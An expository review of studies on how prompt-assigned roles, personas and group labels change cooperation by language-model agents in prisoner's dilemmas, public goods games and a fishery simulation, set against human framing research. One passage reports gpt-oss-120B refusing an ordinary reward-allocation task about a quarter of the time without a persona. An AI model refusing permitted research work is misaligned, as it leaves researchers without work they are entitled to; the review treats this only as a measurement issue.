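# Roles, Personas and Institutional Identities as Ways to Change Cooperation Among Language Agents

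## What it means to give a language agent a role

A language agent is a program in which a language model reads a situation described in text and chooses an action. Researchers have these agents bargain, share resources and play simple games against one another, partly to simulate people and partly because companies now use agents to act for people. Whoever sets up an agent usually begins by describing who it is, such as a fisherman, an elected government, a cooperative person or a member of the blue team. This description is called a persona. A persona that names a social position with expected conduct, such as steward or negotiator, is a role.

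A role can be a single line of text that leaves the payoffs unchanged, but it may still matter a good deal. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, observe that current models have no very firm dispositions towards cooperation, and that the role a researcher suggests can change their behaviour dramatically. Measuring that change requires knowing what role the researcher assigned, what game the agents were playing, and what they would have done without the role.

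### From a line of text to a choice

Researchers normally assign an agent's role in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had agents play four parties to an environmental dispute. Their template is typical. The system message begins with "You are", followed by a name, a description and the instruction to decide on an action. A second message contains the scenario, a transcript of events so far and the two available actions. The model replies in a fixed format with the key of one action and a short rationale, and the program scores the key.

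An agent's memory is also text. In the repeated games in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents* (Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues, 2026), the prompt for each new round lists both players' earlier choices, the points they earned and the running totals. The role line stays the same length while this history grows, and over a long interaction the agent's behaviour can move away from the role, which researchers call persona drift.

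A language agent gives its choice in words, so researchers need a rule for turning the reply into a move. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) let models answer freely and matched each reply to one of two options. If the match failed, they asked again up to twice, and after a third failure they recorded the uncooperative option. They also required that such failures make up no more than 2% of decisions, which limited the rule's effect on the results. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead had the model write a strategy once, in plain language, and then turn it into code that plays the whole game. The assigned attitude therefore shapes a policy written in advance, and the model never sees the individual rounds.

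### What researchers assign

"Role" is used loosely for several different interventions. Two further studies test the cases least like an ordinary job title. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, sorted agents into arbitrary groups with names like Blue and Gold. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, made one agent a manager with the power to fine the others.

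| Assignment | Sample line | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Trait persona: a disposition | "You are cooperative." | Han and colleagues |
| Role label: a bare title | "You are the [role] agent in this game" | Manoranjan and Gaikwad |
| Role description: a title with motives or circumstances | "You run a major manufacturing conglomerate, balancing profits and public scrutiny." | Manoranjan and Gaikwad |
| Institutional identity: an office held for others | "You represent the elected government, balancing public welfare, economic growth, and political costs." | Manoranjan and Gaikwad |
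| Group label: a tag of membership | "A7 (Blue team) gave you (Gold team) 4 of 10" | Chen |
| Real power: new actions | "As manager, you have a punishment budget of 10 tokens." | Seyedin and colleagues |

These need separate treatment because a change in behaviour would mean something different in each case. "You are cooperative" is almost an instruction to cooperate, so if cooperation rises, the model has followed the instruction and we have learned little about roles. A bare label states no motive, so any effect it has must come from what the model associates with the title. A description supplies motives. The industrialist's text, for example, states a preference for "profitability and flexibility", so an agent that pollutes after reading it may be acting on that preference rather than on the job title. An institutional identity gives the agent obligations to other people. A group label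 marks which agents are on the same side without prescribing any conduct, and it has no meaning unless other agents have labels too.

Prompts often combine a role label with a goal. In the fishing simulation in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), the prompt begins with the label "You are John, a fisherman", and the same paragraph gives every fisherman the goal of optimising long-run income. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) uses separate fields for the role and the goal, which is to maximise the agent's own earnings, so a researcher can change the role without changing the goal.

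### Three games in which self-interest and group interest part

Most of the evidence comes from social dilemmas: situations in which each agent gains by not cooperating, but all do worse if none cooperates.

The simplest of these games is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that Sakai and colleagues use, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns a player 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects, so each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. But if both reason this way, they get 2 points in total instead of the 6 they would have had if both had cooperated.

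Mutual defection here is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Mutual cooperation is not, since either player could raise its score from 3 points to 5 by defecting. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily desirable. Manoranjan and Gaikwad also built games in which the environmentally friendly outcome is the equilibrium, so an agent maximizing its payoff and one trying to protect the environment make the same choice. A high rate of "reaching equilibrium" can therefore mean a lot of cooperation or none. If the game is repeated, a player can also respond to defection by defecting in a later round. That response is impossible after a round that both players know is the last. Sakai and colleagues found that GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning and no assigned personality, often cooperated until the last of ten rounds and then defected.

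A public goods game spreads the same conflict over a group. In the version of Seyedin and colleagues, five players each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally, so a player who contributes *c* tokens earns

(20 − *c*) + 0.32 × (total contributions),

where 0.32 is 1.6 divided by 5. Each contributed token costs its owner 1 and brings that owner back 0.32. It also brings 0.32 to each of the other four, which makes 1.6 for the group. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 32 tokens; if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. But one player who keeps everything while the other four give everything ends with 45.6, and the four get 25.6 each. Contributing nothing is the best reply to anything the others do, so universal free-riding is the equilibrium of a single round.

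In the last game, earlier rounds affect later ones. Piatti and colleagues put five fishermen on a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month they catch as much as they like, and the remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses permanently. Catching 10 tons each is sustainable because the remaining 50 grow back to 100. If one fisherman takes 20 while the others take 10, the remaining 40 grow only to 80. To restore the lake, everyone must then cut the next catch to 6 tons. Over the two months, the greedy fisherman has caught 26 tons and the others 16 each, instead of 20 each, and the group has caught 10 tons less in total.

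If all five fishermen take 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and each finishes with 20 tons, compared with 120 for a year of restraint. In the 2024 experiments, Llama-3-70B and Claude-3 Haiku, both long since superseded, used up their shared resource in the first month of every run. Unlike in the other two games, even a purely selfish player has a reason to hold back in the fishery, because the fish left in the lake are next month's income. This matters for interpreting roles, because restraint may reflect either concern for the group or merely patience.

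### Fixed payoffs and the role effect

To isolate the effect of a role, researchers need fixed payoffs, meaning that the actions and their stated rewards stay the same while the role changes. Giving a role real powers breaks this condition. In the public goods game above, a player who keeps all 20 tokens gets 13.6 more than by contributing them. The manager in Seyedin and colleagues' experiments can spend tokens on punishment, and each one takes 3 from its target. Spending five tokens therefore takes 15 from a free-rider, more than the 13.6 gained by free-riding. A worker who starts contributing under such a manager may be responding only to this change in payoffs.

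The same study shows how easily a second change can accompany the intended one. Grok 3 cooperated in 16% of its decisions in groups without a manager and 100% in groups with one, which Seyedin and colleagues attribute to enforcement. But the managed groups could also exchange messages, while the 16% groups could not. In a separate experiment without a manager, communication raised Grok's cooperation from 4.5% to 95%, so enforcement may have added rather little.

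Keeping the strategic structure the same is not enough either. The payoff numbers and the sentence that states the goal must also stay the same. Han and colleagues multiplied every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by a constant, from 0.01 up to 1,000. In theory this is the same game in different units, but cooperation shifted substantially, in different directions for different models. Huynh (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, studied a game in which six players pay into a shared pool to avert a possible catastrophe. When the prompt stated that only the agent's own payoff mattered, most models contributed less in the condition with no risk of catastrophe; a more neutral wording had no such effect. A role description that includes its own goal therefore changes both the role and the goal.

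Another difficulty, which careful prompts cannot remove, is that the researcher holds only the *stated* payoff fixed. Perrault and Wilder point out that nobody knows quite what models want. A model cannot spend its points, so experiments rely on it to play along with rewards inside the scenario. Han and colleagues make a related concession about their own test, which predicts unchanged behaviour only for an agent whose whole utility lies in the stated penalties. A role might work by making the points matter less, or by prompting the model to consider what a person in that position ought to do (the "logic of appropriateness"). Holding the stated payoffs fixed therefore rules out only one explanation for a role's effect, that the stated incentives changed.

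The role effect is the difference in cooperation between two role conditions at fixed payoffs, in percentage points where possible. Here is an example with invented figures. Agents play 1,000 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma under each of three prompts. Those with the label "steward" cooperate in 720 rounds, those with the label "trader" in 450, and those with no role in 600. The role effect of steward against trader is

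72% − 45% = 27 percentage points.

The steward label raises cooperation by 12 points relative to the no-role condition, and the trader label lowers it by 15, so more than half of the gap between the two roles comes from the word "trader". A study without the no-role condition could easily miss this and report that stewardship makes agents cooperative.

### Ceilings and baselines

Suppose, still with invented figures, that the agents without a role had cooperated 97% of the time. The steward label could then have raised cooperation by at most 3 percentage points. This ceiling effect is common in this field because many models already cooperate often without a role.

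In Chen's experiment, the limit of the scale at first hid the effect of shared history. Agents divided ten points between a member of their own group and an outsider, and could keep none. A bare group label led the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Terra to favour its own side by 9.57 points out of a possible 10. Ten rounds of shared history added only 0.43 points, the most it could add. When Chen let agents keep points for themselves, the label's effect fell to 2.25 points and the effect of history rose to 7.75.

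The choice of measure can also create a ceiling. Seyedin and colleagues count any contribution above zero as cooperation. By that measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 100% of the time at baseline, while giving 10 of its 20 tokens. With public messages it gave all 20, but its cooperation rate stayed at 100%. There can also be a floor. Qwen Plus gave nothing at baseline, so a role that made it greedier would have had no visible effect. Researchers can address these problems by recording the amounts given and varying the opponent. Sakai and colleagues varied the opponent and found that adding a personality profile barely changed GPT-3.5-turbo's behavior with partners who cooperated or reciprocated, since it was already cooperating with them. The profile substantially raised its cooperation with partners who always defected or chose at random.

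Comparing a role with a no-role baseline shows which way the role shifts behavior, but the baseline is not neutral. A model without an assigned persona falls back on the default assistant, the character it shows after training, so a role effect measures the difference from roughly a "helpful assistant". *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links this default character to a particular direction in the model's internal activity. The default is agreeable. On a standard personality questionnaire, the three OpenAI models that Sakai and colleagues tested averaged between 4.24 and 4.27 out of 5 for agreeableness, compared with 3.66 for people.

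Researchers also build their baselines differently. Sakai and colleagues leave out the personality text, which is the cleanest method. Han and colleagues' main experiment compares cooperative with selfish personas and has no neutral condition, so it shows the difference between the two but not which persona changed the agents' behavior. In Manoranjan and Gaikwad's no-persona condition, the prompt told agents that they were players in a strategic game and should choose by the payoff information. Their comparison therefore mixes the effect of removing a role with that of adding an instruction to attend to payoffs. It is also unclear whether this condition kept the role labels. According to the main text it did, but the prompt in the appendix reads "You are Player i".

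Even a well-built baseline can be noisy. Seyedin and colleagues ran groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash without a manager or messages in two experiments, and cooperation was 96% in one and 55.5% in the other. With at most five trials per condition, a role effect of 20 percentage points in that set-up would be hard to tell from chance.

Finally, agents sometimes refuse the task. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) asked the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B to allocate rewards by group. The model refused 23.8% of the time with no persona, but only 2.5% and 1.9% of the time with an agreeable and a disagreeable persona, respectively. A researcher who counted refusals as failures to cooperate could therefore find a role effect of about 21 percentage points even if the role did not change how agents allocated rewards when they did the task. Dropping the refusals avoids this error, but it limits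 the baseline to the roughly three-quarters of replies in which the model made an allocation.

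## Why a role could change behaviour when payoffs stay the same

In standard game theory, a player called a steward and a player called a trader face the same problem if they have the same options and rewards, so they should make the same choice. If they choose differently, either they are not choosing by weighing rewards, or the role has changed something they weigh besides the stated rewards. Social scientists debated these two explanations and tested them on people long before language models existed.

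### Two ways to choose

The first explanation comes from the study of institutions. March and Olsen (1998), in *The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders*, contrast two logics of action. Someone who follows a logic of consequences picks the option whose likely results best serve their aims. Someone who follows a logic of appropriateness asks which of their identities the situation calls for and does what that identity requires. For example, a judge may step aside from a friend's trial because judges do not try their friends, without working out what would happen otherwise. Olsen and March, in *The logic of appropriateness*, add that people follow such rules because they see them as natural, rightful, expected and legitimate.

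The two logics suggest different ways to influence people. Changing incentives can influence people who calculate consequences. For people who do what they consider appropriate, March and Olsen write, the way to influence them is to offer a different interpretation of themselves and their situation. A role line in a system prompt offers a language agent such an interpretation.

March and Olsen think most real decisions involve both calculating rewards and following the rules of an identity, and they describe several ways in which the two might combine. One possibility is that people rely on whichever is clearer, so they calculate when rewards are precise and the identity is vague, and follow the identity's rules when it is clear and the rewards are not. If language agents do the same, a bare label like "steward" would have little effect in a game with an exact payoff table, and more in one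 whose payoffs are hard to work out. Another possibility is that people enter a relationship for gain, acquire an identity through experience within it, and shift from calculating to following that identity's rules. A role would then influence an agent more as a long game went on, which is the opposite of persona drift.

### Behaviour as pattern completion

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), a group led from Google DeepMind, turn the logic of appropriateness into a theory of how minds work. They use a language model as their model of the mind, and say that they treat "humans like AIs and AIs like humans". One of their examples shows why a role might be so effective. AI researchers once worried about how to specify, rule by rule, what a cleaning robot may throw away. Developers can instead tell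 a robot built on a language model to behave as a human janitor would, because it can already distinguish a stray phone, which probably belongs to someone, from a sweet wrapper, which does not.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism as predictive pattern completion. In its example, a woman named Alice sees an apple and a banana on a table. This observation enters a kind of mental workspace, and her memory adds two relevant lines of text, that she is hungry and that she likes apples. A network like a language model then receives the question "What does Alice do next?" and supplies a likely continuation, that she eats the apple. If her memory also contains a friend's request to save him the apple, the likely continuation is that she eats the banana. Alice never assigns a value to either fruit. Her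 liking for apples is a line of text that makes some continuations more probable.

For harder choices, people behave as if they ask themselves a chain of questions, with each answer becoming part of the context for the next. Leibo and colleagues call such a chain a decision logic. In the rational chain, a person asks what the options are, what would follow from each, and which has the highest expected value. In the appropriateness chain, a person asks what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation.

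People learn both chains and when to use each, so rationality is one norm among others. In some jobs, the norm is to calculate. An economist whose paper violates the axioms of expected utility will have it rejected, and a manager who decides without a defensible cost-benefit analysis may suffer professionally. Likewise, a language model told to maximise quarterly profits will produce profit-maximising actions because business texts continue that way, and it needs no inner drive for profit to do so.

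The theory also gives a reason why a role might fail. Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which someone can state and hold in mind, from implicit norms, which long repetition has built into the network itself. They argue that when the two conflict, behaviour usually follows the implicit norm, just as changing a model's weights changes its behaviour more robustly than prompting does. A role in a system prompt is explicit, so if training has made a model cooperative by habit, one line calling it a trader may not be enough to change how it acts.

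### One dilemma, worked both ways

Suppose an agent plays a single round of the five-player public goods game from the previous section, and its prompt calls it the steward of the common fund. For each token it contributes, the agent gives up 1 and gets back 0.32.

In the rational chain, the agent lists the possible contributions, works out what each would earn, and chooses the equilibrium contribution of zero. The calculation does not use the word "steward", so replacing it with "trader" does not change the agent's choice.

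The appropriateness chain starts with the situation, in which five people are deciding how much to pay into a common fund. The agent is the steward, the person responsible for the fund. A steward pays in, probably in full, even though this leaves it 13.6 tokens worse off than contributing nothing. If the agent is a trader instead, the situation starts to look like five investors choosing where to put their money. Each token a trader pays in returns only 0.32 tokens to it, so it keeps everything.

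An agent given the role of a trader may free-ride because traders are supposed to, even though the rational account predicts the same choice. Free-riding is therefore not necessarily evidence for the rational account. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to look at what happens when something else changes.

### How rational choice can explain a role effect

Economists can explain a role effect without a second logic. The best-known way is to put identity into the utility function, as George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton did in *Economics and Identity* (2000). In their model, people care about both material rewards and how well their conduct fits their social category. Suppose that a steward in the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section loses the equivalent of 2.5 points by defecting. Defecting against a cooperator is now worth 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, which is less than the 3 points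 for cooperating. Defecting against a defector is worth 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, which is less than the 0 for cooperating. The steward therefore maximises utility by cooperating in either case. A large enough material reward can still outweigh the role. If the reward for exploiting a cooperator rises from 5 points to 6, exploitation is worth 3.5 and the steward defects against cooperators.

A role might instead change what the agent expects of others. This would make no difference to a purely selfish player, since defecting is best either way. But suppose the player dislikes exploiting a cooperator as much as losing 3 points, and doesn't mind defecting against a defector. If it expects the other player to cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 3*p* and defecting is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so cooperating is better when *p* is above one half. When both players have these preferences,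 the game has two equilibria in which they do the same thing, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and which one they reach depends on what they expect of each other. A cue that raises *p* from 40% to 60% switches the player from defecting to cooperating without changing its preferences.

This works best for a cue that everyone can see, such as the name of the game. A role in a private system prompt is less effective because it gives the agent no direct information about the other players. The agent would have to assume that they received similar prompts, which may be a reasonable guess if they are copies of the same model.

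Language agents have another reason to respond to a role, because developers train them to do what users want. An agent told "You are the steward" can infer that the user probably wants it to act like one, and give little weight to the points in the game. Psychologists call the human version a demand effect, in which participants guess what the experimenter wants to see. This explanation is hard to rule out because any role prompt can hint at the behaviour the user wants.

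These accounts do make different predictions:

| What the role changes | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The agent's utility | The role effect shrinks as the reward for defecting rises, but remains when the agent already knows the other player's move |
| Beliefs about others | The effect disappears when the agent knows the other player's move, or when nobody else has a choice to make |
| Beliefs about the user's wishes | The effect disappears when the prompt states what the user wants and explains that the role was drawn at random |
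| The script that the agent follows | The agent copies what earlier holders of the role did, even if this benefits nobody |

The last row comes from Leibo and colleagues, who call an actor sensitive to convention if editing the precedents in its memory changes its behaviour. To test this, an experimenter could show a new steward the records of earlier stewards who emptied the lake. A change in behaviour would not be conclusive on its own, because a utility theorist could reply that the records changed the agent's idea of a good steward, and a belief theorist could reply that they changed its expectations of the other players. The evidence would be stronger if the agent copied its predecessors even after being told the other players' moves and the user's wishes.

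### Is the appropriateness theory simpler?

Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory is preferable to rational-choice theories by Occam's razor. Rational-choice theories assume a mechanism that maximises utility, and the theorist must also supply a utility function for every context. Pattern completion is a single mechanism that also produces preferences.

That count leaves out most of the theory's content. The theorist must now supply a trained network instead of a utility function, and everything the theory implies about stewards and traders is contained in that network. Nobody can inspect the human version of the network. Leibo and colleagues assume that a language model trained on a large enough body of culture is a good proxy for it.

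The theory can also explain either outcome. If the steward cooperates, it followed the steward's script. If it defects, it followed the norm of rationality, and the network selected which norm applied. March and Olsen noted in 1998 that each side can restate the other's explanations in its own terms. Those who believe in consequences treat rules as devices that save people from bargaining afresh each time. Those who believe in appropriateness treat calculation as one more rule, attached to certain identities. Simplicity therefore cannot settle the dispute between the two theories.

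The theory is better grounded for language agents, because the network exists and anyone can question it. A researcher could ask a model what a steward would do in ten games, record the answers, and then check whether the model acts that way when given the steward role. A utility theorist could estimate the steward's identity cost from one game and use it to predict behaviour in the other nine. More accurate predictions would favour the method that produced them. Neither method has an obvious starting point for arbitrary group labels like Chen's Blue and Gold. The first lacks one because there is no traditional way for a member of the Gold team to behave.

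One of the theory's premises, as Leibo and colleagues stated it in 2024, is that the most powerful AI systems came from imitating human language and not from reinforcement learning. This is less true now, because developers have since used reinforcement learning heavily to train models that reason before answering. A model trained to obtain rewards may be closer to a maximiser than one trained only to continue text.

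### What people do when the game gets a new name

*Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* describes a 1974 study in which people cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma when told it represented "international negotiations" than when told it represented "economic bargaining".

The best-known experiment is in *The name of the game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004). Stanford undergraduates and Israeli fighter pilots played a prisoner's dilemma over several rounds. Half were told it was called the Community Game, and half were given a stock-market name (the Wall Street Game, for the students). Cooperation in the first round was about 30 to 40 percentage points higher under the community name. Residential assistants at Stanford and flying instructors in Israel, who knew the players, had predicted who would cooperate, but their predictions did not help identify who would.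 They also underestimated the name's effect, changing their estimates by only 15 to 20 points when asked how a player would behave if the game were called something else.

Later experiments suggest a smaller effect. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) lists eleven comparisons, including the 34.6-point gap in cooperation that Liberman and colleagues found with 48 participants. Ellingsen and colleagues found a gap of 18.5 points in 2012 with 448 participants, and Columbus and colleagues found 10.7 points in 2020 with 204. In a study of 52 people, those who played a "Community" game cooperated 8.9 points *less* than those who played a "Banker" game. None of the studies that compared a label with no label found a statistically significant difference. The name seems to matter most when researchers compare two names that pull in opposite directions, so comparing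 a steward with a trader could also show a larger effect than comparing either role with no role.

The same paper reports a new experiment with 188 people in Zurich, who played a public goods game in groups of four. The game's name did not affect what they contributed in a single round. When they played ten rounds with changing partners, they contributed more in the Community Game than in the Wall Street Game.

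A name may change behaviour by changing players' beliefs about each other. Two results from Ellingsen and colleagues fit this explanation. The effect of the name vanished when some pairs chose in turn, so that the second player knew what the first had done. It also vanished when only one of the two players had a choice to make. A dictator game, in which one person divides money and the other has no say, offers a similar test because the divider does not need to predict anyone's move. *Do People Care about Social Context?* (Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues, 2011) tried labels in that setting and found that they hardly affected people's generosity.

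Beliefs can even reverse the usual result. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), an experiment in which some players moved before others, contributions were significantly higher under the Wall Street name. The difference disappeared after accounting for players' beliefs about one another. This is weaker evidence than results from players who know the other player's move, because people who have already decided to contribute may say they expect others to do the same.

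Beliefs probably explain only part of the effect. In the Zurich experiment, people's social preferences, measured separately beforehand, correlated most strongly with their contributions under the Community name. Under the Wall Street name, participants seemed to set those preferences aside. A change in what seems fitting would produce this pattern, because feelings about strangers seem irrelevant on Wall Street, but a change in expectations alone would not obviously do so.

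Because a role belongs to one player, while a game's name is common to all, the closest human precedent for assigning a role is a study of honesty. Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, asked 128 employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results. Some had first answered questions about their job, which reminded them of being bankers, and others about everyday life. Both groups were offered the same money for each winning toss. The everyday-life group reported 51.6% winning tosses, close to chance, and the job group reported 58.2%.

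Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo (2019) repeated the test with bankers elsewhere and found no significant rise in dishonesty. The appropriateness theory can explain this, since "banker" may carry different norms in different banks, but the first result could also have been a fluke. At the least, an identity that affects behaviour in one population may not do so in another, and there is no reason to expect language models from different developers to be more uniform.

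### Friends and business partners

*Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 on four two-player games, each presented in five settings, including a meeting between two chief executives and a chat between two friends. Each model made 300 choices for every combination of game and setting, and the settings had very large effects on those choices.

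Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, later read the cooperation rates off the published charts. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated as a chief executive but cooperated 98.7% of the time as a friend. LLaMa-2 went from 3.3% to 91.3%, and GPT-3.5 from 8.7% to 32.3%. Averaged over the three models and all four games, friendship raised cooperation by about 44 percentage points. (Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues give a headline figure of 30.7 points because they shrink every difference by 30% as a precaution.) In one of the four games, cooperating is also the best choice for a selfish player. GPT-4 cooperated every time in both settings of that game, so friendship could not raise its cooperation any further.

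All three models are long superseded, so these results are weak evidence of how a current model would behave. But they show that changing the story can move a model from never cooperating to nearly always cooperating while the points stay the same.

It is less clear whether the relationship did this. When Lorè and Heydari asked GPT-4 to explain itself, it referred to two firms that both aimed to maximise profit in the business setting, and to an "ultimate goal" of benefiting the friendship in the friendship setting. The settings apparently gave the players different aims as well as different relationships. Manoranjan and Gaikwad's industrialist has the same problem, because its description included preferences. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues conclude that social framing can change choices with incentives held fixed, but although the points stayed the same, the goals may not have.

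GPT-4's explanation for cooperating with a friend shows that such explanations can settle little about why a role changes behaviour, because it combines three different reasons. The first is that the friendship has value beyond the points, which makes identity part of the utility function. The second is that the friend will probably cooperate too, which is a belief about the other player. The third is the goal that the prompt had apparently given GPT-4, which is a guess about what the user wants. The explanation is also a single reply to a separate query, since the models gave only their choices in the main experiment.

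### Does reasoning lead to free-riding?

If a model free-rides after working through the payoffs, more reasoning might reduce cooperation and perhaps also weaken the effect of roles. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported something like the first of these effects in a comparison of ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game, with 20 tokens each per round and a multiplier of 1.6. In every round, each agent also chose between two groups, only one of which let members spend tokens to reward or punish one another. The prompts gave the agents no goal or role.

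The ordinary models contributed more than the reasoning model. Llama-3.3-70B gave an average of 18.71 of its 20 tokens, slightly more than the 18.3 people gave in the human experiment on which the game was based. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 averaged between 13.7 and 14.9. The reasoning model, o1-mini, averaged 5.39 and gave 5 or fewer in 69% of cases. Its generated explanations included the claim that contributing nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff".

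Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning can undermine cooperation, but their own figures make this doubtful as a general rule. The study came closest to varying only the amount of reasoning when it ran one reasoning model, o3-mini, at three levels of effort. Average contributions rose with effort, from 9.28 tokens to 11.07 to 12.57. This is certainly not evidence that reasoning hurts cooperation, though it isn't good evidence that reasoning helps either, because the highest setting had only a single run and its contributions swung widely. The comparison between o1-mini and Llama doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two models come from different companies and had different training.

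The choice of group complicates the result further. Llama joined the group with rewards and punishments in nearly every round, while o1-mini joined it in only 28%. In the other rounds, nobody could punish o1-mini for contributing nothing. Its low contributions therefore reflect partly its choice of group and partly how much it contributed once there.

Even a clean result would not show that reasoning models no longer follow the logic of appropriateness. A prompt about tokens, multipliers and payoffs looks a lot like a game theory exam question, and the appropriate way to answer one is to find the equilibrium. A role might lead the same model to treat the prompt as a different question.

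More reasoning will not necessarily weaken a role's influence on a model. Leibo and colleagues cite experiments in which people who are better with numbers are also better at explaining away figures that threaten their political identity. Similarly, a model that begins a long chain of thought with "I am the steward" could find increasingly good reasons for stewardship. An experiment could test this by giving one model the same roles at several levels of reasoning effort, with the payoffs and the stated goal unchanged. As effort rises, the gap in behaviour between steward and trader should narrow if reasoning replaces the role with calculation, and hold or widen if the model uses reasoning to support its role.

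## Personality traits and instructions to be cooperative or selfish

An agent that cooperates after reading "You are cooperative" may have obeyed a command, or it may have taken on the identity of a cooperative person and worked out what such a person would do in the game.

An agent that treats its persona as an identity should adapt to its situation. A cooperative person eventually stops helping someone who always cheats, and a selfish person cooperates with a partner who rewards cooperation. An agent that treats its persona as a command should act much the same with every partner, and most reliably when the persona and the options use the same words.

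### Philanthropists and equities traders

Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, wrote three character descriptions for each of four dispositions, without mentioning the game in any of them. The altruists included a "selfless philanthropist", the cooperators a "diplomatic negotiator", the selfish characters a "cunning strategist" and the competitive ones a "ruthless equities trader". Agents in a control group had no persona, or were told only that they were a helpful assistant or a participant in a psychology experiment.

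Three 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 played a single dictator game and a six-round prisoner's dilemma. The options had neutral names such as "Project One" and "Project Two", so a model could not match the word "cooperative" to an option. Phelps and Russell also randomly varied details such as capitalization and the order of the options, so that the results would not depend on one wording.

| Characters | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Share given away in the dictator game |
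|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% | 44% |
| Cooperative | 62% | 38% |
| Control | 56% | 18% |
| Selfish | 41% | 5% |
| Competitive | 34% | 3% |

The personas rank in the same order in both games, so these old models could turn a description of a character into suitable moves in two different settings. The sizes of the effects differ, partly because the control group's starting level differed between the games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the control group already cooperated about as much as the cooperative personas, and the selfish and competitive personas changed cooperation more than the kind ones did. In the dictator game, the control group gave little, so the selfish personas could not reduce giving as much.

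Phelps and Russell had expected selfish characters to cooperate very little with any partner, but a selfish player can benefit from cooperating in a repeated game. The 41% cooperation rate therefore does not necessarily mean that the models failed to stay in character. Each model played against four programmed partners, including one that always cooperated and one that played tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. A selfish player should exploit the partner that always cooperates, because it never retaliates, and cooperate with the one that plays tit-for-tat.

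The June 2023 version behaved a little like this. The odds of cooperating were higher with the tit-for-tat partner than with the partner that always cooperated, 1.56 times as high for its selfish characters and 1.98 times as high for its competitive ones. Its cooperative and altruistic characters treated the two partners about the same. A simple command to defect would not produce that pattern. But the other two versions did not show it, and in the newest version selfish characters played much the same way against everyone, so this is only slight evidence that a model can reason from a selfish identity to a strategy.

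### Agreeableness, or the word "cooperative"?

Psychologists often describe personality by the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Sakai and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 a 44-item Big Five questionnaire 20 times each. All three models scored higher than the average person on agreeableness, openness and conscientiousness. They scored much lower on neuroticism, averaging about 2 out of 5 compared with 3.04 for people.

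The models then played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against five fixed strategies: tit-for-tat, always cooperating, always defecting, choosing at random, and "grim trigger", which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for the rest of the game. In one condition the prompt contained no personality text, and in another it gave the models their own questionnaire scores.

Giving the models their scores either left their cooperation unchanged or increased it. GPT-4o cooperated more with the partner that always defected, and even more with the random partner. GPT-5 cooperated almost 100% of the time with partners that cooperated or reciprocated, but hardly changed its behaviour towards the partner that always defected.

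Sakai and colleagues then set one trait at a time to 1 or 5 and left the other four at their measured values. Agreeableness had by far the largest effect in every model. With agreeableness at 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with any partner. GPT-3.5-turbo also cooperated less, and it was the only model in which another trait, extraversion, had a noticeable effect.

Agreeableness appeared to make language agents cooperate, as it seems to do in people, but this result may show little more than that the models followed the wording of the prompt. The prompt translated each trait score into a sentence. An agreeableness score of 5 became "You are highly cooperative and trusting", while a score of 1 produced a player "strongly prioritizing self-interest and being confrontational". The sentences for the other traits were about things like solitude, planning and worry. Since the two options in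 the game were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", agreeableness was the only trait whose description contained a form of an option's name.

The same wording explains why lowering agreeableness had a larger effect than raising it. The models' measured scores of about 4.25 fell in the band that the prompt described as "generally cooperative and trusting". Raising the score to 5 changed "generally" to "highly", whereas lowering it to 1 reversed the meaning. The condition in which models were given only their own scores was not neutral either, because its prompt described all three as cooperative.

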